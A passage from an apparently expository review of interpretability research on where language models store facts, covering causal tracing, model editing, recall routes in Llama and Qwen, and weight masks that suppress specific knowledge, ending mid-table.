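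They attribute the small effect in Qwen to information taking other paths around the blocked attention layers. When they instead set the attention outputs of five consecutive early layers to zero, the model's top predictions contained far fewer words related to the subject. A narrow peak in the trace did not mean recall depended on that layer alone. But zeroing can exaggerate damage, so this result doesn't settle how much recall depends on those five layers either.

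Restoring an activation can recover an answer that the activation does not contain. For example, restoring the clean embeddings of all the subject's tokens would recover "Seattle" completely, because it would undo the corruption. But those embeddings need only identify the building, and the weights that connect it to Seattle could be in any later layer.

*Too Late to Recall* (2025) gives a more realistic example of the difference between recall and storage. Using attribution patching, a fast gradient-based approximation of activation patching, it found an early site at the subject's tokens and a late site at the last token in every language model it tested. In LLaVA models, which combine a language model with image input, only the late site was active. If the underlying language model's weights still hold the facts, the early site was inactive because the input no longer triggered the usual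 recall route.

### Whether tracing shows where to edit

Meng and colleagues used tracing to choose where to rewrite facts. Their method, ROME (rank-one model editing), treats the second weight matrix of an MLP block as a lookup table from subjects to attributes, and changes it so that it returns a new attribute for one subject. Edits in the middle layers worked well, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored there.

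Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this one fact at a time. They chose 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly and measured how much of each answer's lost probability a five-layer window of MLP outputs restored, taking the largest share at any token. They also used ROME to insert a false object at each of nine layers in turn, and scored each edit by

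rewrite score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

where P is the probability of the false object. If tracing shows where to edit, the score for each fact should be highest at the layers with the largest tracing effects.

The tracing effect barely predicted the rewrite score. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and in most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

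ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which may have left little for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, one of which was to erase the fact. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variance, which left much more for tracing to explain. Tracing explained at most a further 3.2%. The link was strongest when the goal was to make the model give the true answer despite a noisy subject, which is almost the same task as tracing. Further checks with GPT-2 XL, other window sizes and a second dataset gave similar results.

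Hase and colleagues' proposed explanation is that many layers could store a given fact, although only some do. Each layer adds to the same running sum, so an edit in one layer may override what several others contribute. They admit this is puzzling, because swapping a transformer's layers does serious damage, which suggests that it matters where information enters. If they are right, a successful edit may override the original fact without removing it from the weights. Another possibility is that recall takes several steps in different layers, so no single layer is the right one to edit.

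Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, question whether editing is a valid test of location. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model with 1,024 attention heads. They used a probe to find the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Simple edits to those heads made the model more truthful than the same kind of edit to 16 random heads. But when Wang and Veitch optimised the edits, the random heads often did just as well, and both sets came close to the result of fine-tuning across all the heads. When they then edited 24 heads one at a time, editing a single head was enough in five cases.

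This concerns a general behaviour, not a stored fact, but it weakens inferences from successful edits. A successful edit, whether at the traced layer or elsewhere, is poor evidence of whether tracing correctly located the fact.

Results from newer models are mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compared the average tracing effect of each group of layers with the average success of edits there. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in another diffusion model, Dream, where edits kept succeeding beyond the layers where tracing peaked. Even the high correlation is compatible with the findings of Hase and colleagues, who asked whether tracing could predict the best layer to edit for each individual fact. The two averages can peak in the same layers even if the layer with the strongest tracing effect for a given fact isn't the best one to edit.

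Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that location does matter if one looks for the right stage of recall. In their view, methods that measure effects on the output tend to select components that extract an answer late in the network, and miss the more diffuse MLP layers that look up the fact. To find the lookup layers for facts about athletes, they trained probes and chose the layers where the athlete's sport quickly became easier to read from the activations. For CounterFact, they chose MLP blocks that affected the answer through the extraction components.

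They then fine-tuned different sets of components in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B to replace the facts. Edits to the lookup layers held up better than the other edits when they asked for the old answer in a multiple-choice question, or retrained the model on half of the edited facts and tested it on the other half. Fine-tuning only the components found by causal tracing often worked no better than fine-tuning the whole model. Hase and colleagues had mainly measured whether an edit changed the answer. These harder tests suggest that an edit's location can affect how well it lasts, even when many locations work at first.

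## Counting the separate routes to the same fact

Causal tracing can show that an activation restores an answer, but not how many separate ways the model can reach it. Hochman and colleagues search for those ways by asking which layers must process the subject's tokens before the model can complete a prompt, and whether a different set of layers could do the same job. A *route* is such a set of layers, taken in order.

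### Searching for a route

Their example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German". The search also needs a counterfactual prompt, which has a different subject with the same number of tokens in the same position. "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is" serves here, with the answer "English". The search has four steps:

1. *Lock.* Copy the vectors for "Angela Merkel" after some layer into every higher layer, so that later layers can't develop them further. The other tokens still pass through the whole network and can read the frozen vectors. Find the earliest layer at which the model still answers "German". In the example this is layer 9, which becomes the depth limit.
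2. *Isolate.* Choose some layers up to that limit. Feed the subject's embedding into the first chosen layer, and each chosen layer's output straight into the next. Give the skipped layers the vectors from the Bill Gates run, so that a later token reading the subject there finds the wrong person.
3. *Jump.* Send the embedding to the highest layer that still leads to "German". A jump to layer 5 produces "English", but a jump to layer 4 works, so layer 4 joins the route. From there, the longest valid jump is to layer 8.
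4. *Stop.* End the route when locking its latest output gives "German", or when it reaches the depth limit.

Hochman and colleagues look for an alternative route by repeating the search with the network's last layer as the limit. The jumps can now go past layer 9, and the route often ends much deeper.

They call a route minimal if removing any of its layers loses the answer. A greedy search, which takes the option that looks best at each step, may not find the shortest route. Suppose that layers 3 and 8 would be enough, but a jump to layer 4 also works and then requires layers 5, 6 and 7. The search picks layer 4 because the jump is longer, and ends with four layers instead of two. Hadad and colleagues prove that even if a search removes one component at a time until every remaining component is essential, removing several at once may still leave a working circuit. The length of a route found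 by a greedy search is therefore an upper bound on the length of the shortest one.

### Results in Llama and Qwen

Hochman and colleagues used 2,000 CounterFact prompts for each model, all with single-token answers that the model gave correctly.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average layer where the primary route ends | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Average length of the primary route | 5.91 | 7.97 |
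| Primary routes that skip a layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with a different alternative route | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average layer where the alternative ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Average length of the alternative | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Prompts with a working hybrid route | 35.4% | 32.8% |

The lengths count the embedding as a step, and layer numbers start at 0. A Llama route that used every layer up to an end point of 4.61 would therefore have 6.61 steps, but the actual average was 5.91. Gaps are typical of Qwen's primary routes but not of Llama's, two thirds of which skipped no layers. Llama's alternative routes skipped 6.46 layers on average.

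A hybrid route joins the beginning of the primary route to the end of the alternative. When this works, the later layers of the alternative route can continue from a state that the primary route produced.

The end point in Llama is consistent with *Moir* (2026), which uses causal tracing to choose layers for editing and found that the restoring effect in Llama 3.1 8B peaked at layer 4. *Moir* also found the most concentrated effects in Qwen3, although Hochman and colleagues found longer routes in Qwen3 8B than in Llama. These findings are compatible because a few layers can have the largest restoring effects even if recall also needs several others.

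### What the layers on a route contribute

Some steps in a route may combine "Angela" and "Merkel" into one representation, or convert information into a form that later tokens can use. Hochman and colleagues count all of these steps as part of retrieval, so a route of six steps does not mean that six layers each store part of the fact.

Hochman and colleagues also tested whether a route's final vectors were enough on their own. They gave those vectors to all the higher layers and Bill Gates's vectors to all the lower ones. Llama no longer gave the right answer for 44.5% of primary routes and 76.6% of alternatives, so in these cases later tokens must have been reading the subject at intermediate points on the route as well as at its end. But the final vectors were necessary almost every time. When the researchers let the route finish and then overwrote its final vectors with Bill Gates's,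 Llama no longer gave the right answer for 99.5% of primary routes and 95% of alternatives.

The procedure restricts the layers only at the subject's tokens. A layer skipped for "Angela Merkel" still processes "is", so a route is not strictly a sufficient set. Two routes with no layers in common could still depend on a single stored copy of the fact, for instance if both only deliver Merkel's identity to an MLP block acting on the last token.

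If routes only carried identity, the same route should work for any question about Merkel. Hochman and colleagues found that layer use differed between relations, which counts against this explanation, but the ranking of relations by route length was inconsistent between the two models. They also tried to decode the subject's full name from the vectors along each route, and succeeded for only 12.9% of primary routes in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen. A model can use a person's identity without representing it in a form this method can decode, so a shared store remains possible.

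### Available routes and used routes

A route is *available* if it can produce the answer when an experimenter forces the subject through it, and *used* if it contributes to the answer in an ordinary run. Hochman and colleagues show that the alternative routes are available, but acknowledge that the model may not use them, as they may be remnants of training.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, distinguishes preemption from overdetermination using the example of two children throwing rocks at a bottle. In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, so Billy's rock does nothing, though it would have been enough on its own. In overdetermination, both rocks hit together and either would have been enough. The bottle breaks in both cases even if Suzy never throws, so removing her rock can't distinguish them. Mueller knew of preemption in large language models,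 in the form of self-repair, but of no established case of overdetermination.

In the locking test, the model still answers "German" when its vectors for the subject stop changing at an early layer, so it does not need the deeper routes, which process those tokens further. But Hochman and colleagues recorded only whether the top answer was right. The deeper layers might still increase the margin over "English" in an ordinary run. An experimenter could test this by holding the subject's vectors constant in the layers that only the alternative route uses and measuring the logit difference.

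Forcing a route also creates inputs that the network would not normally produce. If a route jumps from layer 4 to layer 12, layer 12 receives a vector that would usually go to layer 5. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily an intervention can push activations outside their normal range. Suppose that all natural activations lie within a distance r of the origin, and two of them are (r, 0) and (0, r). Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the origin. The paper also shows, in constructed networks, that such activations can produce the expected answer through a pathway that natural inputs never activate. In real models, three common intervention methods moved activations outside the natural range, though this alone does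 not show that the methods' conclusions were wrong.

Hochman and colleagues tested the effect of one source of unnatural input by giving each skipped layer the latest vector from the route instead of Bill Gates's vectors. In Llama, the average endpoint of the alternative routes moved from layer 13.93 to 17.73, while their average length changed only from 9.47 to 8.99. In Qwen, the endpoint moved from 18.06 to 20.87 and the length from 10.47 to 10.69. The researchers suggest that conflicting information about another person forces the model to compute the answer earlier, and that without it, a search that prefers long jumps can delay the computation. They conclude that the amount of computation is a property of the task. Comparing two versions of one greedy search gives limited support for this conclusion, but it does show that the depth of an alternative route depends heavily on the method.

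A search can also produce right answers that have little to do with what the model knows. Li, Li and Zhou (2025), in *Skip a Layer or Loop it?*, let a search skip and repeat layers separately for each question, and rewarded it for a correct answer. It found a successful arrangement for more than 60% of the questions the models had originally got wrong. On ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, all six models reached exactly 95.8%, from original scores between 24.8% and 76.0%. Since the final score didn't depend on the original one, the search probably found the rewarded option by trying enough arrangements.

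This problem is less likely to affect Hochman and colleagues' results, because their search considers far fewer arrangements. The right token must also score higher than every other token in the vocabulary, including the answer that the counterfactual vectors favour. Running the same search on the Merkel prompt with "French" as the target would still be a worthwhile control. If the search found routes to "French" nearly as often as to "German", the alternative routes would be poor evidence of stored knowledge.

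### Different routes and independent copies

The figures of 80.1% and 82.7% count any route that differs from the primary route as an alternative, even if the two differ by only one layer. The alternatives rely on deeper layers on average, but any layer they share with the primary route could still be a single point of failure.

Hybrids raise the number of routes without necessarily adding protection. Suppose the primary route uses layers 2 and 4, the alternative uses 9 and 14, and a hybrid uses 2 and 14. Removing layers 2 and 9 breaks all three routes, and breaking just the first two would also take two removals.

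Routes that look different may also carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task of copying a token from earlier in the prompt. They varied how common the tokens were, and the circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections. But connections found with one kind of token also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. The study tested copying rather than factual recall, but it shows why finding two different sets of components is weak evidence of two mechanisms.

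Hochman and colleagues may also have missed many routes, because they tried only two depth limits and each greedy search followed one sequence of jumps. Their results therefore give a lower bound on the number of available routes, but not on the number of independent copies of a fact.

### An explanation for the mismatch with editing

Hase and colleagues found that tracing barely predicts where an edit will succeed. Hochman and colleagues think multi-step recall could explain this. If recall requires several transformations in different layers, an editor can change the answer by interfering with any of them, wherever the fact is stored.

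They did not test this by editing a model, but their explanation implies that edits should work better in the layers on a fact's route than in those the route skips. Some existing results make this doubtful. Edits to GPT-J succeeded at nearly every layer tested, and it would be surprising if recall needed all of them. Edits to the diffusion model Dream also kept working beyond the layers where tracing peaked, even though *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* found that disabling the later MLP blocks did less harm. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override what other layers contribute. This fits the results better because it does not require the edited layer to be necessary.

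### Counting routes that do not overlap

Counting non-overlapping routes would help show how hard a fact is to erase, because under the hitting rule the count is a lower bound on the size of an erasing set. The bound holds only if each route is a sufficient set and the other components do not interfere with it.

Checking every combination is feasible only in very small networks. Méloux, Portet and colleagues did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) for networks with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained on simple logical functions. They found many circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. Llama's 32 layers alone have about 4.3 billion combinations, and dividing the layers into smaller components would produce more.

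A more practical method is to find one route, exclude its components and search again. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) used this kind of exclusion for a related purpose in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*. They prompted models for the same fact in several formats, such as an open question, a multiple-choice question and a true-or-false statement. For each format, they searched for a set of attention heads and MLP neurons, excluding any that an earlier search had selected. In OLMo-2-7B, with facts about countries' official languages, disabling the set for one format reduced accuracy in that format by 29–89%. Accuracy on the other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8%. The sets hardly overlapped even when the searches could reuse components.

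Disabling one of these sets damages recall in its own format, so the sets are not backups for each other. Because they differ by format, a count made with sentence completions, like Hochman and colleagues', may not apply to other kinds of question. To count backups, an experimenter should keep the format fixed and drop the requirement that removing a set must harm recall, because removing a set with a complete backup would not harm it.

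Another method penalises overlap instead of forbidding it. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, used it on the name-completion task in GPT-2. They found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that each scored 100% when all other connections were set to zero. The circuits shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of their combined total. When they removed the first circuit from the full model, the second did not work as a backup, even though 1,193 of its connections were still in place. Accuracy fell to 46.2%, roughly what guessing between the two names would give.

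Circuits that overlap only slightly may not be separate routes, because the few connections they share can matter a great deal. The circuits found in 20 searches had 11 connections in common, and three of those 11 scored 86.7% by themselves. Removing any one of the three from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. Because the model still worked without a connection that all 20 circuits contained, it must have had at least one working circuit that the searches missed.

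When a search bans the components of each route it finds, the order of discovery also affects the count. If the routes are {1,2}, {3,4} and {2,3}, finding {2,3} first breaks the other two and gives a count of one, although {1,2} and {3,4} do not overlap and would give a count of two. The experimenter should start from several different routes and report the largest number of non-overlapping ones found. For each set of routes, the experimenter should then test each route with the others disabled, using average activations instead of another subject's, and check that it still recalls the fact under several wordings.

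Whole layers are probably too coarse for this count. Not counting the embedding, Llama's average primary route has about five layers and its average alternative about eight and a half. Only four routes of roughly those lengths would fit into 32 layers without overlapping, and if every route needs the first layer, the count can't exceed one. Searching over attention heads and neurons would remove that limit, but it would mean testing many more combinations.

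## Finding the smallest set of weights whose removal silences a fact

When the components are single weights, there are too many combinations to test one by one. The upper half of GPT-2 small alone has about 42.5 million weights in its attention and MLP matrices. An experimenter can instead use gradient descent to train a *parameter mask*, which is a list of weights to set to zero. If the model can't recall the fact with those weights set to zero, they form an erasing set.

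Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues trained such masks for GPT-2 models of four sizes in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models* (2023). Each mask targeted a group of related statements. Seven groups of 11 to 19 statements came from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and three groups of 36 to 40 came from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. In a typical statement, "A message is a type of communication", the model has to supply the last word.

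### Training a mask with four goals

The model's own weights stay frozen. Each weight that the search may remove gets one adjustable number, and every training step does the following:

1. Add random noise to each number and convert the result into a score between 0 and 1.
2. Set the corresponding weight to zero if its score is above 0.5, and leave it alone otherwise.
3. Run the remaining model on the target statements, on other facts and on ordinary text, and compute a loss.
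4. Adjust the numbers to lower the loss.

The on-off switch in step 2 is a problem for gradient descent, because a small change in a score usually doesn't flip the switch. Bayazit and colleagues solve this with a *straight-through estimator*, which runs the model with the hard switch but adjusts the numbers using the slope of the smooth score.

The loss has four terms:

loss = 1.5 × suppression + other facts + general language + λ × size

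The suppression term is the KL divergence between a uniform distribution over all tokens and the remaining model's prediction on the target statements. It is lowest when the model gives every token the same probability. The next two terms are KL divergences between the predictions of the intact model and the remaining model, the first on thousands of unrelated statements from the same database and the second on Wikipedia text. The size term is the average probability of removal over the weights in the search. In the second half of training, λ rises from 2 to 3.

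Bayazit and colleagues left out three of the terms in turn, using GPT-2 small, three target groups and two random seeds:

| Loss | Weights removed | Rise in target perplexity | Rise on other facts | Rise on general text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four terms | 1.4% | 378.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| No suppression | 0.5% | −7.2 | −3.2 | 0.2 |
| No general language | 0.8% | 259.8 | 9.0 | 25.9 |
| No other facts | 0.2% | 21,141.1 | 1,697.5 | 0.2 |

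The mask slightly improves recall of the target statements when the suppression term is removed, and it damages ordinary text when the general-language term is removed. Without the size term, the search stays near its starting size, so the table has no row for that case.

The mask in the last row, which doesn't have to protect other facts, is a seventh of the size and does far more damage to the target, probably because it disables statements of the form "A is a kind of B" in general. It still counts as an erasing set, which doesn't have to spare the model's other knowledge. Most of the 1.4% is therefore due to the requirement to protect other facts. Anyone who reports a mask's size needs to say what else the mask had to preserve.

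*Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2024) found that removing memorised sequences also needed a protective term. The researchers trained four-layer models on number sequences, some of which contained a trigger that made the model repeat a fixed number. A mask trained without a protective term cut recall of the triggered sequences from 99.5% to 1.1%, but it also cut accuracy on normal sequences from 97.0% to 61.6%. With the term, recall fell to zero and accuracy was 96.8%.

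### Weight masks, neuron masks and random masks

For the main experiment on GPT-2 small, Bayazit and colleagues searched the upper six of the 12 layers and compared each learned mask with random masks that removed the same share of each matrix. They also trained masks that had to remove all of a neuron's weights in a matrix together. On the WordNet groups, averaged over three seeds, the results were:

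| Mask | Share removed | Rise in target perplexity | Rise on other facts | Rise on general text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, weights | 1.4% | 590.9 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Random, weights | 1.4% | 24.3 | 14.6 | 2.2 |
| Learned, neurons | 4.7% | 715.9 | 22.2 | 4.1 |
| Random, neurons | 4.7% | 23.8 | 8.3 | 8.3 |

The learned weight masks damaged the target much more than random masks did and barely affected the controls. The result on ConceptNet was similar, with a rise of 636.4 on the target and 2.8 on other facts.

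Neuron masks were less selective. They harmed other facts more than random neuron masks did, but harmed general text less. Bayazit and colleagues suspect that each neuron takes part in many facts, so removing one also disturbs facts outside the target. A weight mask can cut some of a neuron's connections and keep the rest, and none of the weight masks removed an entire neuron. Sakarvadia and colleagues also found that weight-based methods removed memorised text from Pythia models better than neuron-based ones.

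The average rise of 590.9 may overstate how well the masks silenced the facts, because two groups had much larger rises (2,216.9 and 810.5) than the median group (221.8). On a logarithmic scale, the average loss was 1.1, which means the right answer kept about a third of its probability. In the "communication" group, it kept about half.

The model also predicted these statements poorly before any weights were removed. The starting perplexity of 162 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.6% for the right word, whose average rank was 45. Many of the statements would fail the usual test for a stored fact, which is that the model completes the prompt correctly. The experiment shows that a mask can selectively weaken an already weak association, but not how many weights someone would have to remove to stop a model from answering "Paris" when it gives that answer a high probability.

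### From a percentage to a number of weights

A mask covering 1.4% of the 42.5 million weights contains about 595,000 weights for a whole group of statements. Dividing by the average group size of 14 gives about 42,000 weights per statement, but this estimate is accurate only if no two statements share a weight, which is unlikely for statements about related words.

The count is also only an upper bound on the smallest selective erasing set, and Bayazit and colleagues' own results suggest that it is a loose one. They repeated the search in GPT-2 small with different numbers of layers available, on four target groups and two seeds. Converting their percentages into counts gives:

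| Layers searched | Share removed | Weights removed | Rise in target perplexity | Rise on other facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 3 | 0.8% | 170,000 | 1,185.0 | 4.2 |
| Top 6 | 1.4% | 595,000 | 870.4 | 0.4 |
| Top 9 | 2.7% | 1.7 million | 669.7 | −1.4 |
| All 12 | 4.4% | 3.7 million | 242.7 | 11.8 |

The smallest erasing set can't grow when more layers become available, because a mask confined to the top three layers is still allowed. Yet the masks grew more than twentyfold and suppressed the target less, so the wider search evidently missed much smaller solutions. The comparison is not perfectly even, because the top-three masks harmed other facts slightly more than the top-six masks did, though less than the whole-network masks did.

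Other settings change the mask's size. For one group of statements, three random seeds gave masks covering between 0.8% and 3.7% of the weights. In a small test on two groups, tripling the coefficient on general language gave masks of 3.1%, while tripling the coefficient on suppression gave 1.5%. Raising the starting probability of removal from 0.45 to 0.75 roughly doubled the size, from 0.5% to 1.1%. The size also depends on the choice to replace weights with zero, which can do damage beyond the loss of the information they carried.

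The size found under a single penalty is hard to interpret. Training masks under a range of size penalties and plotting suppression of the fact against the number of weights removed would be more informative. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) used penalties from 0 to 1,000 to look for sufficient sets, keeping only the weights a model needs to predict each word from the one before.

For the three groups tested in every size of GPT-2, the masks grew from about half a million weights in the small model to 5.2 million in GPT-2 XL. Their share of the searched weights fell from 1.2% to 0.7%, so knowledge might seem more concentrated in the larger model if only the percentage is considered. The medium and large models needed about 5.4 and 6.4 million weights, so the count did not keep rising with model size. The average for the small model uses three seeds per group and the others use two, and one mask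 for GPT-2 medium failed to suppress its target at all.

None of these counts measures how many weights store the facts, because removing a few of the weights that recall depends on can block it while leaving most of them in place. *LACUNA* (2026) found that OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters couldn't reliably memorise planted personal details when training could change only 1% or 2% of their weights, but could when it could change 5%.

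### Different masks for the same facts

When Bayazit and colleagues repeated the search with another seed, they got a largely different mask. They report an overlap of 3 to 4% between the masks for the same statements, calculated as shared weights divided by all the weights in any of the masks. They then removed various combinations of three masks from GPT-2 small:

| Weights removed | Share | Rise in target perplexity | Rise on other facts | Rise on general text |
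|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mask | 1.2% | 379.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| In any of the three | 3.1% | 1,984.4 | 44.9 | 4.7 |
| In at least two | 0.5% | 4.9 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| In all three | 0.1% | 7.9 | 3.7 | 2.1 |

The sizes in this table show that the 3 to 4% is the overlap among all three masks. Weights in all three make up 0.1% of the searched weights, and weights in at least one make up 3.1%, so the overlap is about 3%. The same sizes imply that an average pair of masks overlaps by about 11%, while two random masks, each covering 1.2% of the searched weights, would overlap by only 0.6%. The masks therefore share many more weights than random masks would, although most of each mask is still different. Part of the excess arises because the masks are densest in the same layers.

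The shared weights don't seem to store the facts, since removing them barely affected the target. Masks for *different* groups of statements, trained with the same seed, also had a three-way overlap of 3.6%, about the same as masks for the same group. The shared weights are probably useful for suppressing any statement of this kind.

These numbers may be wrong, because the appendix gives the same figures, to the last digit, for combining masks across different groups of statements. One of the two sets is probably a copying error.

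There are three main ways to explain why different masks work.

Finding many separate erasing sets suggests that a fact depends on long routes that can be cut in many places. It is evidence that the fact is spread out, but weak evidence of how many backup copies the model holds. Hochman and colleagues' alternative routes make redundant copies plausible in general, but such copies don't easily explain why several separate masks each erase the fact. If a model had several complete copies, removing one would leave the others, and the mask would not work. Among the earlier four-component networks, the one in which any component is enough has only one erasing set, containing all four components, while the one that needs all four has four sets that don't overlap.

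The masks only weakened recall, so a milder version remains possible in which each mask removes one of several partial contributions. All three masks together raised perplexity by 1,984.4, well over three times the 379.1 from one mask. That overstates the support for this version, because perplexity is an exponential score and exaggerates joint effects. The three groups started at an average perplexity of about 168. One mask raised this about 3.3-fold and all three together about 12.8-fold, which are losses of roughly 1.2 and 2.5 in log-probability. The joint loss is about twice the single loss, which is less than three single losses added together. This comparison therefore shows no sign of a backup that takes over until the last copy is gone.

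A mask can block an output in many ways. It can cut the route to the answer at the subject, at the attention heads that extract the answer, or at the last step before the output. It can also leave that route intact and disturb something else, so that wrong answers become more likely. The search has a lot of freedom because it chooses among 42.5 million switches to suppress fewer than 20 statements.

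*The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) drew 20 random masks for small Qwen2.5 models and let reinforcement learning change only the 1% of weights that each mask selected. Training with nearly every mask matched training the full model, and the masks overlapped no more than chance would predict, so a set of weights that works is not necessarily special. The choice of weights is less free when suppressing a fact, because random masks did not suppress the target in GPT-2 small.

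Optimiser noise probably explains some of the variation in mask size, because the search adds random noise at every step and may pick up many weights that contribute nothing. But noise can't explain why removing only the weights the masks share fails to suppress the facts. If the masks differed only because of noise, each would consist of the same essential weights plus a random remainder, and removing the shared weights should be enough.

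These results best fit the idea that different masks block a long route in different places. The neuron masks give this some support. They overlapped by 34–44% across seeds, and removing only the neurons common to all three raised perplexity by 63.9 on the target fact and by 3.5 on other facts. The weight masks also repeatedly fell in the same places, including one attention head in layer 7 and two in layer 12. Different weight masks may therefore cut different connections within the same larger structures, which would make the location look stable across heads even though the choice of individual weights looks arbitrary.

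Bayazit and colleagues also removed further weights at random. The target statements did not come back, so the suppression did not depend on removing one exact set of weights. This makes the suppression more credible, but it does not show whether the mask removes stored information or blocks its use.

They also trained masks to find weights that could express the target statements with the other searched weights switched off. Such a mask needed 0.2% of the weights. Removing those weights from the full model raised target perplexity by 154.0, but also raised perplexity on other facts by 83.5. Combining this goal with the original four produced masks containing 4.3% of the weights. Evidently, the weights that can produce an answer by themselves are not the same as the weights the full model needs specifically for that answer.

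### Whether a mask removes the fact or one way of asking for it

Bayazit and colleagues tested weight masks for three groups on 20 wordings not used in training. Target perplexity rose by 492 to 916, and they conclude that the suppression generalises. This is doubtful because GPT-2 small, before masking, already had an average perplexity of 3,231 on the new wordings of target statements. If these groups were typical, the rises were only 15–28%, whereas the masks had at least doubled perplexity on the training wordings. Either most of the suppression failed to carry over, or the model recalled the facts too poorly under the new wordings for the test to detect much suppression.

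A second test used CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with five options. Bayazit and colleagues found 363 test questions that they could link to ConceptNet statements, trained a mask to suppress those statements, and then fine-tuned the remaining model to answer questions. The changes in accuracy on the 363 questions, in percentage points, depended on how much of the model they fine-tuned:

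| Fine-tuning | Accuracy of intact model | After weight mask | After random mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer layer only | 37.2% | −14.4 | −3.2 |
| LoRA, small added matrices | 48.7% | −4.0 | −1.8 |
| All weights | 42.8% | −3.6 | +2.4 |

With only a new answer layer, the masked model scored 22.8%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. With LoRA, the learned and random masks differed by about eight questions. To see whether the loss was specific, Bayazit and colleagues split the questions in half and trained a mask for each half. Each mask lowered accuracy on its own half by an average of 3.6 points more than on the other half. So some of the loss was specific to the suppressed statements, but some wasn't, and fine-tuning could make up for much of it.

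Where the search was done may explain why suppression is sometimes shallow. Bayazit and colleagues searched only the upper half of GPT-2 small, and their masks were densest in the attention matrices. The masks may mostly have disrupted the extraction of answers and left the earlier lookup of facts intact.

Guo and colleagues compared the two stages by training weight masks in the same three models that they had fine-tuned. Some masks could zero weights only in the MLP layers that look up a fact, while others could zero weights in components chosen by causal tracing or attribution patching. When the task was to forget which athletes play basketball, the masks on the traced components needed to zero far fewer weights to bring accuracy on the training prompt to zero. But those models still picked "basketball" in multiple-choice questions, where only the masks in the lookup layers worked.

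The smallest mask was therefore the least thorough. An optimiser that can mask weights anywhere in the model also tends towards the shallow solution. When Guo and colleagues trained such a mask for 16 CounterFact facts and kept only the highest-scoring weights, a few million in all, it zeroed 1.3% of the weights in the extraction heads and only 0.1% of those in the lookup layers. They set the size of these masks with a threshold, so the count doesn't estimate how many weights the 16 facts need. The advantage of the lookup layers was also less general than the basketball result suggests, because masks for CounterFact showed no significant differences on paraphrased prompts.

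### Masks for single facts in larger models

Elhelo and colleagues used an adapted version of this method to find their format-specific sets of attention heads and MLP neurons in OLMo-2 and Gemma 2 models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. The suppression term pushes the probability of the right answer towards chance, which is 25% for a question with four options. For multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, it also rewards the model for choosing a wrong option. This makes it harder for the mask to succeed by destroying the model's ability to answer such questions.

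They also added a term for sufficiency. They replace the subject with meaningless tokens such as "xx", restore only the selected components' activations from a normal run, and check whether the answer returns. For countries' official languages in OLMo-2-7B, restoring these activations recovered 69–102% of the lost accuracy, depending on the format. As with causal tracing, this does not mean the selected components are sufficient.

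Elhelo and colleagues also used the masks to measure entanglement. Their score averages three quantities: how far the mask falls short of silencing its target, how much it harms other facts in the same format, and how much it harms the same fact in other formats. A score of 0 means the mask silences its target completely and does neither kind of harm. Across 15 combinations of model and dataset, the score averaged 0.11 for formats in which the model must produce the answer and 0.21 for formats in which it must recognise it.

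Even with a selective mask, the model could often still recall the fact. In Gemma-2-9B, zeroing the components for a landmark's country lowered accuracy by 20–72% when the model answered immediately, but only by 12–30% when it reasoned step by step first. Zeroing the components for a different format lowered immediate accuracy by at most 8%, but accuracy with reasoning by 11–31%. Reasoning apparently lets the model use components that it would normally use for other kinds of question. A mask trained on immediate answers therefore finds a set of components whose removal erases the fact only for that way of asking.

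### Locating weights without running the model

Training a mask for every fact takes a lot of compute. Armengol-Estapé, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Statically Locate Knowledge in Large Language Models?*, tried a search that takes much less. Each MLP neuron has a list of incoming weights as long as the vector that represents a token, so one can compare the two directly. They took the vector for "CEO", found the neurons whose incoming weights were most similar to it, and set those weights to zero. The method needs no prompts or training, and they applied it to models with up to 176 billion parameters.

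They tested the models on the names of 500 companies' chief executives, with national capitals as a control:

| Model | Units zeroed | Executives | Executives, random units | Capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.1% | 69% | 98% | 100% |
| OPT-6.7B | 2% | 7% | 87% | 100% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 2% | 14% | 76% | 71% |
| Bloom-176B | 0.1% | 46% | 92% | 100% |
| Bloom-176B | 2% | 15% | 87% | 99% |

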